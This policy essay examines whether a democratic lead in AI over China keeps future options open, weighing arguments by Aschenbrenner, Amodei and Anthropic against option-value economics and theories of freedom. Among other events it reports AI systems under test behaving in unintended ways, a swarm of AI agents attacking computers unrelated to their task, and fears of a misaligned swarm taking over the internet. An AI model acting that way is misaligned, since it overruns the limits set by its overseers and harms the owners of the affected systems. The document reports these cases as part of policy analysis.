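# Does a Democratic Lead in AI Keep Future Options Open?

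## The AI competition between the United States and China

The United States and China are home to almost all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the best AI chips and the machines that make them. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry. It has also used its dominance in rare earths, metals used in guided missiles, drones and many other products, to retaliate against new American restrictions. The two countries still trade and negotiate. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

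### Basic terms

A model is a program whose abilities come from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months. Developers train models in two stages. Pretraining builds a model's basic capabilities and takes a great deal of computing power, while post-training refines how the model handles particular tasks, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model. Others, many of them Chinese, publish the weights, letting anyone with enough hardware run and adapt the model.

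*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's supply, according to a White House figure reported in Fortune and cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Developers can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in another country instead of owning them, and much of the policy of late 2026 concerned such rentals.

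*Export controls* are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries or firms. Sellers have to apply for a licence, which officials refuse by default for some buyers. American controls also cover certain goods that foreign companies make abroad, so Washington can restrict sales of chips that never enter the United States.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. A developer can legitimately do this with its own models, using a large one to teach a smaller one that costs less to run. The dispute is about using a competitor's models without permission. In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic claimed that the Chinese developer Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 user requests through Anthropic's Claude models and presented the answers as its own, NDTV reported. The Chinese government called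 the American accusations groundless. Moonshot, which like Anthropic has an interest in being believed, has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most people who use the term mean a system that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a capable person. The usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the Chinese term is less dramatic than the English one and suggests wide use across many industries more than a threshold to be crossed.

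*Superintelligence* ordinarily means a system far better than the best humans at almost everything. Recent official documents can be confusing because the Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. When the two governments announced regular talks in September 2026, the White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called the same talks the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

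### Developers, chipmakers and governments

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* divides the Chinese developers into two groups by their finances. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are conglomerates with large incomes from other businesses, and they probably hold big stockpiles of advanced American chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are smaller, lose money, and have to keep releasing models to raise funds. A shortage of compute therefore threatens these smaller companies first, though their models have for some time trailed the American ones by only about six months.

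Nearly all of these companies would like to train on chips from Nvidia, a Californian firm that designs the processors and has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. American chip policy therefore depends on a small ally, the Netherlands, and a small partner, Taiwan, whose factories are about a hundred miles off the Chinese coast.

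China is trying to build the same chain at home. Huawei designs AI processors under the name Ascend, and SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer, makes them, though SMIC has limited capacity and cannot yet produce the most advanced chips. CXMT has started making a type of high-speed memory that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Even so, Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Mint cites a forecast by the bank UBS that domestic firms could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. That share measures independence from foreign suppliers more than the quality of Chinese chips, since it would also rise if foreign chips stopped arriving.

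The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export rules, though the White House and the Treasury have recently become heavily involved in them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has become the administration's main spokesman on AI talks with Beijing. In China, the State Council, or cabinet, issues the national AI plans.

### From 2017 to December 2026

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's English translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), China would keep pace with advanced levels elsewhere by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world’s primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also set a target for the industry's value at each date, ending with a core AI industry worth more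 than 1 trillion yuan in 2030. It acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and core algorithms, among other things. In Washington, attention focused on the 2030 target, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017.

The chip controls followed on 7 October 2022. The rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required exporters to get a licence to sell China certain high-performance chips, items for Chinese supercomputers, and a range of chipmaking equipment. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories making chips above a set level of sophistication faced a presumption of denial. The last of these provisions took effect on 21 October, and the Bureau reinforced them with further rules on 17 October 2023. Officials cited military concerns (weapons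 of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons) and China's surveillance of its own citizens. According to Transformer, the controls were also motivated by a worry that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. That may well be right about some of the people involved, but the 2022 announcement does not mention AGI.

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in May 2024, when the American lead looked comfortable. It looked less so after 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and let anyone download it. Donald Trump returned to office the same day and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American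 companies. Other Americans drew the opposite and equally plausible lesson that chips needed guarding.

The new administration soon dropped a rule on chip exports to the rest of the world that Biden's officials had issued on 15 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the decision on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying. The administration published its own programme on 23 July 2025. White & Case's *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy* lists its three parts as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Later that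 year Trump and Xi agreed a truce in which Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths and Washington cut tariffs. The truce has made American officials wary of pressing China too hard on technology.

A dispute about the speed of AI development broke out in mid-September 2026, after AI systems under test had behaved in ways their developers did not intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers should pace their work so that safeguards and outside evaluation can keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democracies and, eventually, some agreement with authoritarian governments, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. Trump attacked the idea, and Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

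Amodei and Trump were closer on China than their quarrel suggested. Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He also accepted that the lead limits how much American companies can slow down, because their Chinese competitors will overtake them if they slow by more than that lead. Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips while allowing sales of the weaker Nvidia H200. Beijing has in effect blocked those sales so that Chinese companies will buy Chinese hardware.

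On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres would need an American licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. The department also announced new licensing requirements for chip shipments to five other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

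The rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Bessent had said that four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist; Megaspeed says it complies with the law, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post over his links to a Megaspeed executive and got it back 11 days later, after what the board called "input from senior levels of the United States government", as quoted in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

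Beijing threatened countermeasures. The new restrictions may affect Chinese developers sooner. Z.ai's next flagship model, due in November, is late, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both forecasts came from unnamed people within weeks of the rule, so they should be treated with caution. Chan told VOA that he expects the American lead to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time.

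The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held a warm meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that nobody has yet publicly explained how the channel for AI incidents will work or what it will cover. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes this alongside Xi's statement in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

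### What each side is trying to win

The American side has held at least two views of what winning the AI competition with China would mean. Several of Biden's officials thought that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would hold a lasting advantage. Essays by Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner spread this view widely in 2024. If it is right, denying China chips clearly makes sense. Sacks and others around Trump doubted that AGI was close. For them, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and in that case it can make sense to sell China some chips so that its developers stay dependent on American hardware.

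Chinese policy fits neither picture neatly. The government's AI+ Initiative, its broadest statement of AI strategy, aims to spread AI applications through the economy, and Transformer notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Chinese developers are racing along other lines of progress, partly because of the constraints they work under. But published plans are weak evidence of what a government intends, and the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Stronger evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would need.

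The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race has also served the interests of people making it. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The rivalry is real, as the chip controls and rare-earth restrictions show, but this self-interest is a reason to examine each premise of the argument for winning.

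The argument for a democratic lead in AI is that if the United States and its allies stay ahead of China, they will have time to make AI safe and no authoritarian state will be able to set the terms for everyone else, so choices about the future will stay open. It matters whose choices these are, because those of the US government, the Chinese government, allied governments, states in neither camp and ordinary Americans may not all stay open together.

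## The argument for a democratic lead, premise by premise

The fullest statements of the argument come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and Amodei's company, Anthropic. All three want democracies to stay ahead, but they differ on how large the lead must be and what it is for. A *lead* is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months.

### Four versions of the case

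In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, which he called an intelligence explosion. He thought developers might have to slow down during it, perhaps by six months, or move much of their compute to *alignment*, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Democracies with a "healthy lead" of about two years could "cash in" part of it to do this, but a two-month lead would leave them "no margin at all for safety".

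A *margin* is the part of a lead that one side can give up without falling behind. On Aschenbrenner's numbers, a six-month delay would shrink a 24-month lead to 18 months but turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. This assumes that the rival keeps its own pace and gains nothing from copying the leader.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about medicine, poverty and work, and devotes only a few paragraphs to the case for a lead. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would hold military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped democracies could turn this lead into a durable advantage. He called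 the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a serious rival. The passage does not mention using the lead to make AI safer.

Amodei took the name "entente strategy" from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation. In December 2024, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote a related proposal, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). It called for an intelligence and defence agenda that goes far beyond checking whether companies' products are safe. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank that published it, describes its aim as a global coalition ready to respond when bad actors use AI as a weapon, which is a more defensive goal than an eternal 1991. RAND's researchers have not all settled on one strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial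 Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) laid out six, along with some steps they thought the country would not regret taking in any case.

By May 2026, the proposal specified how long the lead should be and when to secure it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if Washington tightens chip controls, acts against distillation and promotes exports of American AI. In the scenario Anthropic prefers, American models have that lead in 2028 and are extending it, so China does not match their 2028 abilities until 2029 or 2030. In the scenario it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic expects the contest for advantage to continue and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

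Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also demanded a slowdown, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

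*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express finds an unresolved tension between this plan and his call for a larger lead over China, since the United States would have to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It could do both if tighter chip controls slowed China more than caution slowed American companies. But in May Anthropic had estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead", so a delay of a year or two would probably use up the lead unless China slowed down as well. He would therefore need coordination with authoritarian governments, the last of his three steps, to get much of the time he wants.

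### Six premises

None of these authors lays out the argument in numbered steps, but their reasons fit together like this:

1. A large enough lead in advanced AI gives the side that holds it the power to set terms for others.
2. If democracies do not lead, an authoritarian state will.
3. An authoritarian lead would be harder to reverse than a democratic one.
4. Democracies can win a lead and hold it.
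5. They would use it for caution and openness.
6. Pursuing the lead does not itself destroy the options at stake.

The conclusion is that democracies should pursue a lead to keep future choices open. Dropping either of the last two premises would leave only the weaker conclusion that a democratic lead is better than an authoritarian one. That may be true, but a democratic lead could still close off many choices.

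| Premise | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Amodei, October 2024 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Amodei, June and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A lead gives power to set terms | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts |
| 2. Otherwise an authoritarian state leads | Asserts | Assumes | Asserts | Asserts |
| 3. An authoritarian lead is harder to reverse | Asserts | Assumes | Asserts in part | Asserts |
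| 4. Democracies can win and hold a lead | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts |
| 5. They would use it for caution and openness | Asserts caution, hopes for openness | Asserts openness, omits caution | Assumes | Proposes ways to secure it |
| 6. The pursuit does not destroy the options | Sees the danger, thinks a lead is safer | Assumes | Assumes | Seeks talks with Beijing |

**Power to set terms.** Aschenbrenner supports this premise mainly by analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years in AI would give as large an advantage as the coalition had. The comparison depends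 on how quickly AI leads to working weapons, and he grants that many frictions could slow this down. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), similarly suggests that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Anthropic also makes a more modest claim, that the political systems in which the best AI is built will shape the rules and norms for its use. This is easier to believe, but shaping norms takes much less power than imposing terms on a nuclear-armed rival, and a lead that is enough for the first may be far too small for the second. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last,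 and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should matter so much less.

**Who leads if democracies do not.** Aschenbrenner thinks a full Chinese effort should be planned for, though he doesn't claim to know it will happen. He argues that China could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers.

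It is also possible that neither side will lead by much. Anthropic fears this scenario for 2028, with the harm coming from how close Chinese models are and how widely China uses them. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, treats something like this as unavoidable. It expects China to reach advanced AI, probably within a handful of years, and recommends rules that would apply regardless of who is in power. Anyone who prefers a large lead to such rules has to show that near-parity is dangerous in itself. Aschenbrenner tries to, arguing that if a few months' advantage could be decisive, each side would fear that the other was about to break away, and an arms-control agreement would be unstable. But this argument depends on his view of how decisive a lead would be.

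**Whether an authoritarian lead is harder to reverse.** Rulers have always needed other people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot their opponents, and those people can refuse. Aschenbrenner argues that perfectly obedient robotic police and soldiers would remove this check, and with it the risk of coups and rebellions. Anthropic uses the same reasoning but stresses the scale of repression more than its permanence. Amodei's June essay calls AI-enabled repression "potentially permanent".

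The reasoning is plausible, but all of it could apply to democracies as well as dictatorships. Amodei acknowledges that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench itself, and he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with the most capable AI on their own. The comparison therefore depends on whether courts, elections and legislatures would restrain a democratic government that no longer needed people's cooperation to use force.

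**Whether democracies can hold a lead.** Anthropic offers the most evidence for this premise. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it closed China's remaining routes to American chips. More compute lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and better models speed up the next round of research. In 2024 Aschenbrenner also thought the United States only had to keep its lead, but he expected China to steal the key ideas unless American companies greatly improved their security.

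If the policy works as Anthropic hopes, China will get the AI capabilities of 2028 a year or two late. That delay can set lasting terms only if the leading side uses it to build something that will last after its rival catches up, such as a treaty, foreign dependence on American technology, or a military position from which the rival cannot recover. These differ greatly in how many choices they leave everyone else. So even if democracies can hold a lead, we can conclude little about how it would affect future options until its supporters specify what they would use it to build.

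**Caution and openness.** A comfortable lead over China removes one reason for American developers to hurry, but they still have reason to hurry because they also compete with one another. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that a neck-and-neck contest with China would push companies to release models early and make governments reluctant to regulate. But in its preferred scenario, the American lead keeps growing and nobody gives up any of it to move more cautiously. That scenario's "critical breathing room" is for setting rules and norms, and the paper does not say that any company would use it to delay a model.

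Amodei's September essay gives this premise more support, because he proposes ways to bring about caution rather than predicting it. He wants outside evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety promises, and Anthropic has already committed to admitting them. Shared limits on the pace of progress would need government support, partly because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. That support is far from certain, since Trump has rejected the idea.

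The premise about openness has less support. Aschenbrenner says only that he hopes "dearly" that the winners will resist the temptation to impose their own plan on humanity. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls Amodei's division between good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and points to the American government's recent conduct. Some supporters of a democratic lead share part of this concern. In *The Bitter Struggle*, former White House officials Buchanan and Collins argue that democracies must not lose, but they see the greatest difficulty inside democracies, where AI forces choices between security and liberty and between speed and caution.

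**Pursuing a lead could destroy the options it is meant to keep open.** Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, at least early on, because a country that is about to fall permanently behind may try to disable its rival's data centres while it still can. He proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is clear, and concludes that a large lead is still probably the safest course. The physicist Max Tegmark replies in *The Hopium Wars* that only machines would win such a race.

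Anthropic, by contrast, expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and does not discuss what Beijing might do while the gap is opening. The early signs are discouraging. After Amodei's September essay, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But angry editorials are easy to publish, and this one does not show that China would risk a war.

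The plan for a democratic lead includes removing some options. In his June essay Amodei lists export controls among the measures that "preserve optionality", meaning that governments which act early can respond more quickly once the risks are clearer. An *option* is a course of action that a named actor can still choose later without another actor's permission, and the controls take one away from a Chinese developer that wants to train on Nvidia's best chips. Proponents may well think this loss is justified, but they have to weigh it against the options they expect the lead to save.

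### Denial, time and plural values

Proponents often argue in the same paragraph that a lead keeps authoritarian rivals from setting the terms, allows more time for safety work and preserves many different ways of living. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false.

A rough balance of power, if it lasted, would be enough to prevent a rival from dictating terms to democracies. Democracies would need a large lead only if that balance were unstable or if they had a broader aim, such as preventing human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, which is one of the purposes Amodei gave in 2024.

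A leader that slows down to work on alignment gives up some of its lead, so a government that refuses to let the gap shrink cannot slow down. Amodei's preferred solution is to widen the lead first and then slow down together. Whether or not that works, the months of lead used for alignment cannot also be kept for military superiority.

Aschenbrenner makes a separate case for plural values. He says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and that people should trust in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition". This is a better reason to keep options open than any in the other texts. If nobody can be sure which values are right, people need to be able to notice and undo their mistakes, and a dictator with an obedient robot army could prevent that for a very long time.

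But the argument also applies to the winner. An American government with decisive superiority would make mistakes too, and its power could make them impossible to correct. Aschenbrenner recognises this and places his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the United States Constitution. That hope is reasonable for Americans, but the Constitution gives no vote to foreigners, who would also live with the consequences.

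The difficulty shows in how proponents use the phrase "lock in". Aschenbrenner uses it for the power of a dictator with superintelligence, while Anthropic uses it for a lead of 12 to 24 months and American infrastructure around the world, both of which it wants. It would be unfair to treat these as the same. A lead that China could close by 2030 is not lock-in in the sense that matters, which is a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change. Infrastructure is a harder case, since a country that builds its economy on American data centres and models may find it very expensive to leave them. The eternal 1991 comes closest to lock-in, because its goal is the lasting superiority of one group of states.

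Amodei could answer that the lasting order would be a free one, in which people could still change their governments and their minds. In his June essay, he promises that every country in the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. That is a serious answer for members, but a weaker one for other countries, because he also recommends making it "less and less attractive" to stay outside the coalition.

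### Who profits from the argument

Altman's 2017 pitch to American intelligence officials was an early case of an AI company using fear of China to ask for money, and critics see something similar in the newer texts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. The company was citing a potential market of $30 trillion and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. The New Indian Express puts the listing's expected value at more than $2 trillion. Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned in January 2026 that humanity might lack the maturity to handle the power it was about to receive, and Quartz already read that essay partly as a "positioning statement".

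All three recommendations in Anthropic's 2028 paper would hold back its Chinese competitors or enlarge the market for American AI, and none would restrict Anthropic. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute for international affairs (oiip), says the race depends on a contest between firms that want to protect their frontier capabilities and others that try to replicate them more cheaply. If that is right, a crackdown on distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the United States.

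Amodei's essays of June and September are harder to dismiss in this way, because in them he asks for rules that would bind his own company, including a government power to block dangerous models. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Large companies can usually bear the cost of audits more easily than new companies can, so even strict rules may help the companies already in the lead.

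Nonetheless, self-interest is an unreliable explanation, because it fits a company that wants to speed up and can be stretched to fit one that wants to slow down. Alberto notes that readings of the September essay range from marketing before a share sale to a plan that is far too weak. The complaint in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, hardly fits a company trying to win at any cost. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips to China, just as Anthropic gains from stopping the sales. One of those policies presumably serves the United States better, so at least one company's interest happens to match the better policy.

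A company's motive therefore doesn't determine whether a premise is true. Outsiders can look into whether Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and the answer doesn't depend on who cites the figure. The motive matters more where the public has to rely on a company's word, for instance about how much Chinese developers have copied from its models or how much AI is speeding up its own research. It is also a reason to look closely at what a company has chosen not to discuss. Anthropic's 2028 paper doesn't discuss whether American developers would ever use the lead to proceed more cautiously, or what China might do to prevent it.

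## What it means to keep an option open, and for whom

In the 1970s, economists studying the environment worked out what it is worth to keep a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) examine decisions such as whether to build on wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. If a government leaves a valley alone this decade, it can still flood it in the next, but it cannot undo the flooding. *Option value* is the value of delaying an irreversible choice like this until one knows more.

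### The value of waiting

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, and at the start of the second period the planner learns how good each use would be. A planner who has left the land alone can then pick the better one. The option value is what this adds, compared with settling everything at the start on the basis of averages:

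option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and max means the larger of the two. The result is never negative, because someone who learns more before choosing can still do what they would have done anyway. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, and Arrow and Fisher called it *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from an older idea that did.

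In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published a similar analysis of business investment. In their analysis, a firm has to decide whether to build a factory before it knows whether the price of its product will rise or fall. They compared the firm's position to holding a call option, the right to buy a share later at a set price. Fisher proves that the two formulas are equivalent, and the comparison shows that waiting has value only for someone who will learn something by waiting and can still change course afterwards.

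Suppose the government leading in AI has to choose between two international orders, A and B, and cannot undo its choice. Order A is worth 10 to it. Order B is worth 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Waiting lowers the government's payoff by 1 but reveals whether B is worth 20 or nothing.

| What the leader does | Expected value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Commits to A now | 10 |
| Commits to B now | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
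| Waits, then chooses | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 13 |

The leader expects 10 from choosing now and 14 from choosing later, before subtracting any loss from waiting. The option value is therefore 4, and the leader should wait if the loss from waiting is less than 4.

OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, written for an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn as the conditions for this kind of value. The example depends on all three. If the leader could later switch from B to A without loss, it could try B at once and switch if B proved to be a mistake. If the leader learned nothing by waiting, it would give up 1 and still have to guess.

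The chance to learn is the least secure of these conditions for AI. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But people learn about the dangers of AI partly by building and testing more capable models, which is why Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023. A government that stops all work for a year may learn hardly anything, while it could learn a great deal by spending that year on safety research.

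The table leaves out the risk that most worries supporters of a lead, which is that a rival might impose its own order while the leader waits. Suppose this would leave the leader with nothing, and committing to A at once would prevent it. Waiting then beats A only if the risk is below about 21 per cent, since 14 × 0.79 − 1 is roughly 10. A lead that reduces the risk can make waiting sensible where it would otherwise be reckless. The claim that a lead keeps options open is sound in this respect, but only for a leader that does wait and learn.

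The policies Amodei groups under "optionality" and foresight help keep options open in different ways. Transparency laws and data on how AI affects jobs help governments learn. Governments learn very little from export controls on chips, which are mainly useful for gaining time.

### When someone else chooses

A smaller state has to live under whichever order the leader picks. It values A at 2 and B at 12, whether or not B turns out to be good for the leader, and it loses nothing while the leader waits. After waiting, the leader chooses B only if B is good for the leader, which has a probability of 0.4. The smaller state's expected value is therefore 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. If it could choose, it would choose B and get 12.

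The leader's patience happened to help the smaller state here, because committing to A immediately would have given that state only 2. If the smaller state instead valued A at 12 and B at 2, committing to A immediately would give it 12, while waiting would give it 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8. The delay that is worth 3 to the leader would then leave the smaller state 4 worse off. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much option value a lead preserves without specifying who holds the option.

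The smaller state that values B at 12 would do better under a generous leader that gave both states' interests equal weight. Committing to B now would have a joint expected value of 8 + 12 = 20, compared with 12 for committing to A and 19 for waiting, so the leader would choose B at once. The smaller state would get the same 12 that it would have got by choosing for itself, but it still wouldn't have an option of its own, since everything would depend on the leader's permission. Political philosophers have long argued about whether that matters when the outcome is the same.

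### Number, worth and control

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to a set of doors. He thought a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to them, what the doors lead to, and "how open they are" (quoted in Pettit 2009, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*). A lead in AI could improve one of these while making another worse.

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that anyone who accepts three assumptions that seem harmless must rank menus' freedom of choice by the number of items on them. The first is that all menus with a single item offer the same freedom of choice, namely none. The second is that a menu of two items offers more than a menu of one. The third is that adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting ranking rule a "naive principle".

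Counting the available options is a poor way to measure freedom in AI policy. It would rank a country that could choose among five nearly identical American models as freer than one that could choose between an American model and a Chinese one. Yet if Washington could cut off all five, the first country's variety would be only nominal. The proof that freedom should be measured this way is useful mainly because anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which assumption is wrong. The obvious one to question is that a new option adds as much freedom to one menu as to another, since it adds less to a menu that already contains something similar.

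The economist Amartya Sen cared about what options are worth, but he also objected to judging a menu only by its best item, as standard consumer theory does. Under that theory, taking away everything except the item someone was going to choose counts as no real loss. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, explains why Sen disagreed. People who can get only A are fortunate if they happen to want A, but they would be stuck if they changed their minds.

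Sen also asked what people are really able to do or be, which he called their *capability*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes it in terms of the valuable "beings and doings" to which people have real access. A country that is legally free to train a frontier model but has no chips, electricity or engineers for the job lacks that access.

Pettit argues that people are not free if their choices depend on someone else's favour. He builds on Berlin's argument that if getting what one wants were enough for freedom, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like their cells. Pettit adds that if a powerful person's goodwill were enough, their dependants could free themselves by flattery. Both conclusions seem absurd. Pettit calls this dependence *domination*, and it exists even while the powerful person leaves everyone alone.

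His standard example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has enormous power over her but, as Prospect's *Book review* puts it, "denies her nothing". For each option, Pettit considers how likely the powerful party would be to interfere if it were friendly, and how likely if it turned hostile. A choice between A and B is secure only if all four probabilities are low. Nora's choices are not secure, because Torvald is unlikely to interfere while he is friendly but not if he turned hostile.

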